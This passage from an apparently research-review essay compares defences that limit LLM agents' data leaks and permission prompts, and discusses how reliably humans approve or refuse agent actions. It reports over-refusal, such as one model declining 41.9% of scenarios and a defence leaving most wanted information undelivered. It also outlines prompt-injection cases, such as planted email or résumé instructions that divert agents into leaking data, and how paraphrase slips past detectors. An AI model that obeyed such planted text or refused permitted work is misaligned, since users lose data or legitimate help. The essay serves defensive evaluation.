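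Zhong and colleagues call such tasks inherently unsafe and say they need the user's confirmation. But the user may well see the prompt as unnecessary, even though it follows correctly from the policy, because they asked for this summary and the page will be harmless on most days. A better screener wouldn't remove this prompt, because it only removes prompts caused by irrelevant data, and this data is relevant.

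### How far the results carry

With so few cases, chance could account for much of the difference between policies. The 95% confidence interval for a miss rate of 4 in 19 is about 9% to 43%. The two screeners differ by only three false positives, which is too few to tell which one is better. The gap between RTBAS and redact-all, 4 misses against 19, is too large to be luck. Even so, the team that designed the system also wrote the tasks and judged the answers.

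The screener also benefited from labels that a working product might not have. The researchers marked where private data appeared in the tools' outputs, so the screener only had to decide which marked regions mattered. A developer who overlooked a field when labeling would get worse results.

The tests date from early 2025, and the AgentDojo agent ran on GPT-4o, now an old model. A more capable model won't necessarily leak less. When Goel and Gurevych ranked fifteen agents, the two best at completing tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, ranked worst on disclosure. GPT-5.4's raw leakage was lower partly because it refused 41.9% of scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 refused only 1.7% and leaked the least of any agent when counting only the scenarios each attempted.

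### Later tests that count leaks

No other group appears to have rerun the 37 cases. The closest later test is in *ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026), which describes a system that checks each value in a proposed call just before the call runs, then sends it, holds it until the user approves, or removes it. Fu and Fu tested the system with four newer models on 120 invented tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare. Half of the tasks set stricter limits on what the agent could share.

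Their main measure is how often the agent sent a value without asking when it should have withheld it or asked first. This is closer to a real leak rate than any measure in the RTBAS test. The results below are averages over the four models. The task success figures for ArguShield assume that a simulated user approves every request.

| Method | Sent without asking, ordinary tasks | Sent without asking, stricter tasks | Task success, ordinary and stricter |
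|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 84% | 76% | 97% and 97% |
| Privacy instruction in the prompt | 4% | 4% | 75% and 69% |
| ArguShield | 9% | 6% | 97% and 97% |

Telling the model to protect privacy prevented the most leaks, but some tasks failed because the agent withheld data they needed, a problem similar to redact-all's. ArguShield recovered those tasks by asking the user, but it leaked slightly more data.

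ArguShield can leak data in a way that RTBAS is designed to prevent. It lets the model see everything and then checks the values the model has written, so an error in that check can release a passport number. If RTBAS wrongly classifies a passport number as irrelevant, it hides the number. But ArguShield doesn't need a developer to label every region in advance, which may make it easier to deploy.

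Fu and Fu's approve-everything figure doesn't measure how many of the requests were worth making. They also scored how well the system's choices to send, ask or remove matched the correct answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect, ArguShield scored between 0.56 and 0.67 depending on the model and the tasks, compared with roughly 0.26 with no protection. ArguShield still made many choices the researchers considered wrong, including some that wouldn't count as leaks.

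A low leak rate can also depend on which tasks a study includes. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that tracks private records and checks every outgoing message, while attackers tried to persuade the agent to reveal those records. Between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items leaked, and the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best rival defence. But none of the harmless tasks asked for sensitive information. Redact-all might do well on tasks like these, because it mainly struggles with tasks that need private data.

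### Fewer misses, more false alarms

Several later tests measured the tradeoff between missed leaks and unnecessary prompts. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 450 people give real personal information to an agent that spoke for them in a group chat with simulated colleagues or relatives. For some participants, the agent asked for approval only when a GPT-4o-based detector found something sensitive in its message.

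Human annotators later checked all 2,250 messages from the study and found that the detector had raised 3 false alarms and missed 61 disclosures. It missed about 16% of the messages that disclosed something sensitive, based on a total of about 376 such messages inferred from its reported accuracy. The misses were 2.7% of all messages. Where the agent relied on the detector to decide when to ask the user, it sent the missed disclosures without asking.

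Zhang and colleagues also tried newer models as detectors. DeepSeek V4 Flash caught 95.8% of disclosures, up from 83.8%, but a larger share of its alarms were false. If they ran it on the same 2,250 messages, its scores imply about 16 misses and 42 false alarms. The user would get many more unnecessary prompts, but still on only about 2% of messages.

*ShadowBench-MCP* (2026) studied a related problem, unwanted routes by which an agent's requests reach tools, and found a steeper trade-off between missed routes and unnecessary reviews. One defence blocked 8 of 14 routes and sent 8 of 48 request–tool pairs for review, all of which were real problems. A stricter defence blocked all 14 routes but sent 21 pairs for review, 7 of which were harmless.

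Another option is to fix the acceptable rate of misses in advance. Xu and colleagues tune their tracker to miss about 1% of the inputs that affect a model's output, a rate guaranteed only on average and for data similar to the tuning data. At that setting, the tracker correctly clears the labels from 44% to 66% of the inputs that have no effect, depending on the model. This is 1.6 to 2.6 times as many as the best existing method they tested. The other 34% to 56% keep their labels, and any of those labels can cause an unnecessary prompt.

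## Can an agent plan its work so that fewer actions need approval?

A screener or detector judges a step the agent is about to take, but the number of approvals a task needs also depends on how the agent carries out the task. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that has to write a report. It could process a set of approved records locally, or fetch a broader dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. Using the outside service requires permission to disclose the data, so the prompt is justified, but the user wouldn't have had to answer it if the assistant had processed the approved records locally.

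Researchers at Microsoft have built two systems that help agents find plans that need fewer approvals. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets an agent move data without reading it. Prudentia, which followed in February 2026, also gives the agent the rules and a second kind of question to ask the user. Unlike selective propagation, neither system estimates which data influenced a call.

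### Moving data without reading it

When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation's, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can use that name in a later tool call, and FIDES fills in the value just before the call runs. Since the model never reads the value, the conversation keeps its label.

The agent can therefore book a flight using a passport number it hasn't seen, which it can't do under redact-all. The program still checks the number's own label before running the call, so the user may get a prompt about the booking. But a search for the weather in Lisbon no longer triggers a prompt.

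Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to read the top three emails in a mailbox and send them to someone on Slack. An ordinary agent reads the emails into its conversation. Any of them could contain planted instructions, so the system can't trust the message the agent then tries to send. With FIDES, the first tool call puts the emails in a variable, and the second sends that variable to the person the user named. The user's request alone determined the tool and the recipient, so nothing in the emails could have changed either.

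If the user wants a summary instead, some model has to read the emails. FIDES gives them to a separate model that can't call any tools. The summary goes into a new variable, which the planning model sends without reading. A malicious email could still distort the summary but couldn't change who receives it.

The separate model can also answer a question in a fixed form, such as yes or no. FIDES records that form in the answer's label, so a policy can let the agent act on a yes or no from an untrusted email but not on free text, which has far more room for planted instructions. Zhou and Zhang point out that even a one-word answer can do serious damage. If the question is whether someone has approved a draft for external release, a false yes is enough for the agent to send confidential data out of the organisation.

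Some tasks can't be done this way. If the user asks the agent to complete whatever is due today in a to-do app, the agent can't choose its next call until it has read the list. Costa and colleagues call this a data-dependent task, as opposed to a data-independent one, where the same sequence of calls works whatever the data contains. FIDES lets the planning model open a variable when it has to, but the untrusted label then applies to the whole conversation, and later actions with real consequences fail the policy check.

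With the policies enforced on AgentDojo, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before it answers. Without the policy checks, it did 6.3% worse than the basic planner, because the variables complicate the model's job.

### Telling the agent the rules

The planning model in FIDES isn't told the rules that the program will apply to its calls, so it may open a variable it didn't need to read and cause its next action to require approval. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri and colleagues try to prevent this with Prudentia, an extension of FIDES.

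Prudentia adds each tool's policy to the tool's description and tells the agent its conversation's current label. Before opening a variable, the agent is supposed to call a planning tool to explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it expects to make afterwards. It then either opens the data as untrusted or asks the user to endorse it. Endorsement relabels the data as trusted, so reading it doesn't restrict what the agent can do next.

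In one of the paper's test runs, the user asked for a summary of a day's appointments and for a password-reset link from a recent email. Both tasks required the agent to read untrusted text. After that, it only had to answer the user, which the policy always allows, so it opened the text without an endorsement and finished without prompting the user. An agent that asked for endorsement every time would have interrupted the user unnecessarily.

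These changes affect only the agent's planning. The program that checks each call is the same as in FIDES, so a bad plan can cause extra prompts or a failed task, but it can't disable the checks.

### Ten approvals or one endorsement

Kolluri and colleagues illustrate endorsement with a harmless email containing ten to-do items, each of which requires an action with real consequences. If the agent opens the email as untrusted, the user has to approve ten calls, but if the user endorses the email, the agent can carry out all ten items after one prompt.

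Now suppose an attacker has added an eleventh item that tells the agent to send a copy of the user's passport to an outside address. With separate approvals, the user gets a prompt for that call. Someone who has just clicked yes ten times may well click yes again, but that mistake releases only one document. If the user instead endorses the email without noticing the extra line, the system gives that line the same level of trust as the user's own request.

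The passport's privacy label wouldn't stop the call either. Prudentia lets a tool send data if the call comes from a trusted context *or* if every recipient is a permitted reader of the data. After the endorsement the context is trusted, so the agent can send the passport to anyone. One mistaken endorsement permits every harmful call the email could lead the agent to make, at least until the agent reads something else that is untrusted. If the attacker had added three such items and each had triggered a separate prompt, a user who caught two of them would still have prevented two leaks.

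The user also has less information to judge by, because an endorsement covers a text and the agent works out the actual calls later. The user can't tell from a harmless-looking item such as "send Ana the usual documents" which documents the agent will pick or which Ana will get them. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the prompts to future work, though they suggest showing where the data came from and how it is labelled.

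A narrower endorsement could keep much of the reduction in prompts. Zhou and Zhang suggest that a system could accept instructions from a manager's task list in advance, but only for a limited set of actions. Similarly, a user could trust the to-do email for creating calendar events but not for sending files, so the eleventh item would trigger a prompt. Prudentia can't express this limit because its trust labels have only two values, trusted and untrusted.

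Prudentia doesn't offer declassification, the equivalent of endorsement for private data. Kolluri and colleagues left it out because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, which the user can judge better one call at a time. But a trusted context is enough to satisfy the rule for sending data, so endorsing an email can have much the same effect as declassifying everything the agent can reach.

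### Counting approvals

Earlier studies of label-based systems mostly reported how many tasks the agent completed with nobody there to approve exceptions, and compared this with an agent whose calls all ran unchecked. Zhong and colleagues evaluated RTBAS this way on AgentDojo. The comparison makes labels look like a disadvantage, but in many real products an agent without labels has to ask a person before it does anything important. Kolluri and colleagues therefore measure how much human approval each agent needs.

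Suppose an agent attempts *n* tasks, and let *τᵢ* be the sequence of tool calls it makes on task *i*. Let *v*(*τᵢ*) be the number of those calls that break the policy and so need approval. The human-in-the-loop (HITL) load is the total number of approvals across the tasks that the agent completes:

HITL load = Σ *v*(*τᵢ*), summed over completed tasks only.

The task completion rate with at most *k* approvals per task is

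TCR@*k* = (number of completed tasks with *v*(*τᵢ*) ≤ *k*) / *n*.

TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes without any approvals, and TCR@∞ is the ordinary completion rate. The formula for HITL load includes only calls that break the policy, but the paper's discussion also counts a request for endorsement as one intervention.

Suppose an agent completes one task without approval, completes a second after three approvals, and fails a third after eight. Its HITL load is 3, its TCR@0 is 33% and its TCR@3 is 67%. HITL load excludes the eight prompts in the failed task, although the user may have had to answer them. Kolluri and colleagues reason that a user would notice the lack of progress and stop the agent. But they report that in most failed runs the agent kept attempting calls that broke the policy, so the user would probably have seen several prompts before giving up. HITL load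 therefore understates how often an unreliable agent interrupts people.

### Results on AgentDojo

Kolluri and colleagues compared four agents on AgentDojo. The basic agent needs approval for every call with real consequences. A second agent makes the same calls but has labels, and asks only when a call breaks the policy. The other two are FIDES and Prudentia. These are the averages over five runs for two small reasoning models from OpenAI:

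| Model and agent | Tasks completed | HITL load | Completed without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, basic | 62.5% | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| o3-mini, basic with labels | 62.5% | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| o3-mini, FIDES | 64.3% | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| o3-mini, Prudentia | 69.8% | 16.4 | 59.1% |
| o4-mini, basic | 70.1% | 48.6 | 32.8% |
| o4-mini, basic with labels | 70.1% | 34.6 | 42.5% |
| o4-mini, FIDES | 75.7% | 36.8 | 53.2% |
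| o4-mini, Prudentia | 73.2% | 19.2 | 59.4% |

With o3-mini, labels alone removed about a third of the basic agent's approvals without changing its plans. Hiding untrusted data removed many more. Prudentia then raised the share of tasks completed without approval by another nine percentage points. Its HITL load was only slightly lower than FIDES's, and the difference could easily be chance. But Prudentia also completed more tasks, and each extra completed task can add to the load.

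With o4-mini, Prudentia needed roughly half as many human approvals as FIDES. It completed slightly fewer tasks, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. FIDES needed about as many approvals with this model as the basic agent with labels, so hiding data in variables doesn't reliably reduce approval prompts if the agent lacks information about when opening a variable will trigger them.

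The benefit depends heavily on the model. With GPT-5 set to high reasoning effort, the load fell from 41.3 under FIDES to 7.3 under Prudentia, which completed 72.7% of tasks without approval and 80.0% overall. With GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, the load rose from 7.8 to 23.8, and the share completed without approval fell from 50.3% to 42.5%. Kolluri and colleagues say that reasoning models cope better with the added complexity. A weaker model given the same rules and choices may make worse plans.

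Prudentia also costs more to run. With GPT-4o, the only model with full cost estimates, an average task cost 3.9 to 6.3 US cents, depending on the setting. That is about twice as much as FIDES and four to ten times as much as the basic agent with labels. Kolluri and colleagues hadn't yet tried to reduce the cost, and they expect further training could help by building the instructions into the model.

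AgentDojo may not be the best test of endorsement. Kravchenko and colleagues note that its tasks tend to have the agent read something and then act on it once, with no later work for an untrusted label to disrupt. Consistent with this, the basic agent using o3-mini completed 62.5% of tasks overall and 54.4% with at most one approval, so most of the tasks it completed had no series of approvals that an endorsement could replace. On longer jobs, such as the ten-item email, endorsement could save more prompts, but one mistake could also do more harm.

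### Why the browser test needed no approvals

Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a 2025 benchmark in which an agent uses simulated versions of the websites GitLab and Reddit. The user asks the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, and the page contains text planted to divert it. Prudentia completed between 50% and 85% of tasks, depending on the model and the site, without needing any approvals. The attacks never diverted it. The basic agent needed between 1 and 3.7 approvals per task on average, and the attacks diverted it in 15% to 61% of cases.

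No actions needed approval because the agent didn't have to read anything other users had written. The researchers labelled the site's own buttons and text boxes as trusted and hid all posts and issue descriptions in variables. To upvote a post, for example, the agent only has to find the button, which is in the same place whatever the post says. The planted instructions stayed in the variables, and every click came from a trusted context.

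Kolluri and colleagues report that FIDES gets similar results on these tasks, so the zero is mostly due to hiding data, not to endorsement or knowledge of the rules. If the user had asked the agent to answer a question in the post, the agent would have needed to use untrusted text. It could have avoided reading the post by having the separate model draft a reply, but if its next action depended on the post's content, the user would probably have had to approve something.

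### Mistakes that labels can't catch

For both metrics, Kolluri and colleagues assume that people always answer prompts correctly. They count approvals on harmless tasks as if the user grants each one, and in the attack tests they assume that the user would stop any harmful call that reached a prompt. In the notation used earlier, this sets *a*, the share of flagged harmful calls that the user allows, to zero. If people pay less attention as prompts pile up, the basic agent would leak more than it did in these tests, and reducing the number of prompts would matter more. But the assumption also hides the danger of endorsement, because a user who makes no mistakes would not endorse a malicious email.

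A label check also doesn't detect when the agent has misunderstood the request. Suppose the user has two contacts named Ana, and the agent sends an itinerary with the user's passport number to the wrong one. No untrusted text influenced the call, so under Prudentia's policy it runs without a prompt. Under always-confirm, the user would at least have seen the address. Kolluri and colleagues accept that labels don't protect against such misunderstandings or details the model makes up, and say that labels can replace human approval only as a defence against attacks.

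The test run with the password-reset link could have gone wrong in a similar way. The agent's search returned two emails, one from the company's support address and one from an AOL address. The agent took the link from the first. If it had taken the link from the second, the policy would still have let the agent show it to the user, because the policy treats answers to the user as harmless.

Costa and colleagues describe a stricter policy that would catch some of these mistakes. It lets the agent send data without approval only if the context is trusted and the recipient is a permitted reader. If the passport's label doesn't list the wrong Ana as a reader, the check fails and the user gets a prompt. But the airline probably isn't listed either, so the user would have to approve the booking as well. Part of Prudentia's low HITL load therefore comes from a policy that treats any disclosure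 from a trusted context as intentional. Goel and Gurevych's shopping list is a counterexample to that assumption, because the agent overshares it by accident.

### Blocked calls with another way forward

Other systems check each call strictly, but when they block one, they tell the agent what it could do instead. FlowSeal, the system that Shim and colleagues tested against persuasive attackers, works this way. It keeps a register of private records and their owners. Before the agent sends anything to a recipient the owner hasn't cleared, a separate model compares the message with the private records the agent has read. If the message reveals any of them, FlowSeal blocks it and directs the agent to ask the owner for permission.

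FlowSeal completed almost as many harmless tasks as the best rival, but those tasks needed no private data. Shim and colleagues also tested legitimate requests that the owner would approve if the agent asked. FlowSeal delivered 32.7% of the private items in that test, while the four rival defences delivered between 61.0% and 85.6%.

Shim and colleagues attribute this to caution, since FlowSeal asked for consent 0.71 times per task, compared with 0.92 to 1.01 times for the other four systems. Caution can't be the whole explanation, because FlowSeal also delivered less per request. Judged only by the number of prompts, FlowSeal would be the least intrusive of the five systems, even though most of the information that people wanted to share never arrived.

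When FlowSeal rejects a message, the agent often rewrites it and tries again, which helps explain why a run took 37% longer than with no defence. Rewriting also increases the risk of a leak, because the separate model's main weakness is missing paraphrased information. If it missed 2% of leaking messages and the agent tried five independent wordings, the chance that at least one got through would be almost 10%.

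APPA, the design by Kravchenko and colleagues, uses labels for this check, so rewording a message doesn't help it get through. When APPA blocks a call, it lists the other routes the policy allows. The agent might have to log a clearance first, get approval for this one call, or pass the data through an approved tool that removes the private parts. One of the paper's test tasks asks the agent to look up a new employee's "onboarding buddy" in a confidential personnel file and email the name to a colleague. An approved redaction tool can extract the name, so the agent can send it without releasing the rest of the file.

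The agent can also open a branch, a temporary copy of the conversation in which it reads risky material. The branch can return its answer in a form fixed in advance, such as a ticket number and a severity level. APPA then discards the rest of the branch. If the policy accepts answers in that form, the main conversation keeps its label. For the to-do email, a branch could return ten dates and times for the calendar. A planted instruction could make the branch return a wrong date, but the branch couldn't return an order to send the passport, because the form has no field for one.

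An approval in APPA covers one exact call and changes no labels. This is safer than endorsement if the user makes a mistake, but without a suitable branch, the ten-item email would need ten approvals again.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on 20 multi-step office tasks with three recent models. APPA completed between 88% and 90% of runs, depending on the model, and no attack succeeded. Comparable agents with open policies completed 90% to 92.5%, but attacks succeeded in 30% to 39.5% of their runs. The protection lowered the completion rate by only a few percentage points.

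Most of that performance depended on the alternative routes. Removing the list of routes from the agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna reduced the share of runs it completed from 88% to 35%. Without branches, it completed 56.5%. Attacks still failed in both cases, so blocking was enough for security, but the agent needed alternatives to finish its work.

The team designed these tasks alongside APPA, so the result probably overstates how well APPA works. On AgentThreatBench, a set of 24 tasks written by other people, APPA again stopped every attack but completed only 64% to 77% of runs. With one of the models and no added pressure to follow planted instructions, a version of FIDES that the team set up completed 72.5% of runs, compared with APPA's 64.2%, but let one attack succeed in 120 runs. APPA fell behind on tasks where the agent had to answer from its stored memory, which the FIDES version did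 not check.

Kravchenko and colleagues don't report a HITL load, so their results don't show how many prompts a user would have faced. In APPA, the approver can be a person, a fixed rule or another model.

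## How often do people refuse the harmful action when they are asked?

Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would stop every harmful call that reached a prompt. When Anthropic included one dangerous command among the permission prompts it showed each of 1,053 testers, 86% of them approved it. If people approve harmful calls that often in ordinary use, permission prompts prevent few leaks, no matter how accurately a detector selects the calls that trigger them.

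### One dangerous command per session

In the experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

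Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic gave the same commands to its reviewing model, a second AI model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of the user. That model blocked 937 of them (89%).

Anthropic reports that the model blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused 6 that the model had allowed. The rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
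|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the model and the tester, the testers would have stopped 6 commands beyond the 937 that the model stopped. This would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, and the testers would still have had to answer all their prompts.

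The testers also refused only 5% of the harmful commands the model allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If the testers and the model had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the model's 116 misses. Some commands were apparently hard for both to recognise as harmful, so multiplying their miss rates would overstate the protection from using both.

A designer could instead use the model as a detector and let the user decide about each command it flags. If the testers had answered as they did in the experiment, they would have approved 800 of the 937 flagged commands. The 116 commands that the model missed would also have run, for a total of 916 out of 1,053, or 87%. In the formula from the first section, *m* is 11% and *a* is 85%, so most of the failures come from the person's approvals.

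That calculation is probably too pessimistic, because people who saw only flagged commands would answer far fewer prompts. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's block rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who click through prompts quickly may also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which would explain part of the drop.

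People who get fewer prompts should also give better answers, because they have more time for each one and more reason to read prompts that are often about a real problem. But the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so people would still approve most of them if there were fewer prompts but they still looked alike.

Older research on security warnings also found that people stop reading them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which few phone users paid attention to permission screens when installing apps, and people accepted consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate.

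### How far to trust the 13.6%

The testers may have been careless because none of their own code was at risk. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than a developer working alone. It's hard to say which effect was larger.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It published the experiment in the post announcing that many Claude Code users would get the reviewing model by default. An outside vendor recorded the answers, but Anthropic commissioned the study. Anthropic hasn't published the commands, so readers can't judge how obvious the danger was.

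The experiment's results also don't include how often the model blocked harmless commands or how often the testers refused them. A program that blocked everything would have scored 100% on this test and been useless. Anthropic measured the model's false positive rate on other data, so the 89% can't be paired with a rate from the same sessions.

The comparison also uses typical testers, who may do much worse than a careful reviewer. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described switching to the reviewing model as "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. The August post still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

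### What a 97% approval rate can show

According to the March account, Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97% and suggested that many users were approving prompts by reflex. That may well be true, but we can't tell from an approval rate without some idea of how many prompts should have been refused.

If 1% of prompts concern a harmful action, a user who reads every prompt and never makes a mistake approves 99% of them. A user who approves everything without looking approves 100%, only one percentage point more.

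In this example, the real users refuse more often than the perfect user, so they must refuse some actions for reasons other than danger, such as disliking how the agent is doing a task. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users became less attentive or that the agent started proposing fewer objectionable actions.

Anthropic contrasts the 3% refusal rate with the 39% rate at which users reject Claude Code's plans. So people don't automatically approve everything the agent proposes. But users can reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, and they have reason to object to far fewer single commands. The two rates would therefore differ even if users read plans and commands with equal care.

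People's efforts to avoid prompts are better evidence that they find them a burden. As of June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed altogether. These users can't refuse actions that the rules or the bypass let through, though bypassing prompts may be reasonable for a throwaway project.

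### Prompts that hide what matters

In Anthropic's experiment, a tester who read the prompt could have recognised the danger. Many real prompts don't give the user that chance.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind RTBAS) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and most come from the issue pages of software projects. The researchers judged that problems with user review had contributed to the misuse in 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, typically because the user had turned prompts off, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. A few reports fell into both groups.

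In one uninformative prompt, an agent asked for permission to run `python3 setup.py`. Approving this runs whatever code the script contains, though the command looks like a routine installation step. In another case, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a chain of commands that checked for the file, edited it and searched it again, and included an option to stop asking about the editing command in future. A user could read either prompt closely and still not know what they were agreeing to.

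These counts don't give a failure rate for prompts. People rarely file a report when they refuse a bad command and nothing happens, so the sample leaves out most of the successes. It also includes 83 reports of weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm. The study does show that some bad approvals have nothing to do with fatigue, and asking less often won't prevent those.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues propose that prompts name the file a command is about to access. If a build script tries to read the user's SSH key, a credential for logging in to other computers, their system pauses the script and prompts the user about the key. It also holds back file changes until the user reviews them at the end of the session. On 112 routine tasks, agents using this system succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions.

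### Showing the consequence

Fewer interruptions don't necessarily mean better answers. In November 2026, Hossain and colleagues tested whether the content of a prompt changes what people approve.

They were interested in actions that look harmless on their own. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted note in a supplier's file gets the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the file name is ordinary. Sending the file is a leak only because the agent copied the raw invoices into it several steps earlier.

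The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and split them into four groups of 20. Each group saw a different kind of prompt. Every volunteer judged six harmful requests and six harmless ones, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
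| Also the exact values in the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last kind of prompt includes the user's restriction word for word, followed by a statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor if sent. The user can open the recorded events behind that statement. The prompt contains no statement that the action breaks a rule, so the user still has to judge whether it does.

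Harmful approvals fell by more than half between the first prompt and the last. The drop is probably too large to be due to chance, even with groups this small. Most of it came from giving people more facts. It is much less certain that organising the same facts around the consequence helped. After adjusting for differences between tasks, the researchers estimate that this reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each version. The team hadn't registered its analysis in advance and describes it as exploratory.

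Even with the shortest prompt, these volunteers refused 45% of the harmful requests, over three times the rate among Anthropic's testers. The two studies differed in their tasks, their participants and how often requests were harmful. Half of the requests the volunteers saw were harmful, so they had good reason to be suspicious, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session of otherwise ordinary work. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare.

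Fuller prompts also lead people to refuse more harmless calls and spend more time deciding, and both effects grow with the number of prompts. Take the 1,000 calls from the first section, of which 10 would leak data, and suppose that people answered as they did in this study. If asked about every call, a user with the consequence prompt would stop about three more leaks than a user with the short description, but would also refuse 58 more harmless calls and spend almost five more hours deciding. If asked only about the 59 calls that the detector in that example flagged, the user with the consequence prompt would still stop about three more leaks, but would refuse only three more harmless calls and spend 17 more minutes deciding. Detailed prompts therefore make much more sense when something has already filtered out most of the harmless calls.

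The statements in the prompts also have to be accurate. The volunteers always saw correct statements, but a working product would have to generate them. In a separate test, the team's monitoring program detected 107 of 120 violations, missed 7, and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other 6. When the program misses a violation, the prompt could still look detailed and reassuring, and Hossain and colleagues warn that people may trust such a summary too much. They suggest testing whether reviewers can catch an incorrect summary.

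### Reading a message for private data

How people respond to dangerous commands is an imperfect guide to how they would respond to leaks. A command that deletes a database looks out of place in a permission prompt, but a private detail in an email can seem like part of a well-written message.

Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, asked 300 people to write a message, such as an update to their team or a reply to their mother. Each participant then saw an agent's version and said whether they preferred their own, preferred the agent's or liked both. The researchers had chosen agent messages that disclosed sensitive information, such as the user's money troubles or confidential details of their work. They didn't mention privacy until after participants had chosen, when they asked each one how harmful sharing each item would be.

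On average, participants' own drafts disclosed 15.7% of the items they later rated as harmful. The paper reports that this figure rose to 38.4% in the messages they chose, or to 55.0% if participants who liked both messages are counted as accepting the agent's.

The higher figure doesn't match the paper's breakdown of participants. Eighty people rated nothing as harmful, and another 71 chose a draft with no harmful disclosures over the agent's message. That leaves at most 149 people, or 50%, who could have accepted a leak by their own standards, but the paper's count is 181. That count may include the 58 people who accepted the agent's message and saw no harm in it. In the same breakdown, at least 93 people, or 31%, accepted a message containing everything they considered harmful. The true figure on the looser count is therefore probably between 31% and 50%, roughly two to three times the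 rate in people's own drafts.

Sixty-four of those 93 people accepted the agent's message, then rated some of its contents as harmful once the researchers pointed them out. Most of the 64 had written drafts of their own that contained no harmful disclosures. In explaining their choice, 56% praised the amount of detail in the agent's message. The disclosures made the message more specific, which may be part of why people chose it.

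Rejecting the agent's message didn't always mean that someone had spotted the leak. Only 85 of the 300 participants both preferred their own draft and gave privacy as a reason. Another 60 preferred their own draft mainly for other reasons, such as its more personal tone. Those 60 might accept leaks from a later model that learned to imitate their style.

Asking the user for approval also protects other people less than it protects the user, because users may approve leaks that the person affected would object to. Participants were most concerned about disclosing their own finances or travel plans. Those who played a therapist posting about a patient's recovery, or an editor revealing details of an unreleased book, rated the disclosures as less harmful on average.

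Choosing between two drafts differs from answering a permission prompt. Someone who prefers the agent's draft might still remove a sentence before sending it, and 64% of participants said they would want to review a message first. But participants had just written their own version, which real users of an agent wouldn't do. Zhang, Guo and Li think this may have made them more alert, in which case the problem would be worse in practice.

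People notice even less when they have no reason to check. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people do realistic work with agents that an attacker had secretly compromised. In one task, a note hidden in a résumé biased the agent's advice about whom to hire. Only 8.6% of participants noticed anything wrong, and in some tasks technical experts did worse than other participants. The study measured noticing, not refusing, so this figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 13.6%. It also found that warnings worked best when they interrupted the task and were easy to verify.

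### Does asking less often help people spot leaks?

Few experiments vary how often an agent asks for approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares three ways of supervising a simulated assistant. The closest other experiment is the group-chat study by Zhang and colleagues, whose agent asked for approval of every message, only when its detector found something sensitive, or never. All three versions showed the same reminder about sensitive content.

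Afterwards, the researchers checked whether participants had recognised that the agent's messages contained private information. Among those whose agent could access all their data, 68% had recognised this when the agent asked only about suspicious messages, compared with 62% when it always asked and 58% when it never asked. People who got fewer prompts felt more in control, although they had less say over what the agent sent.

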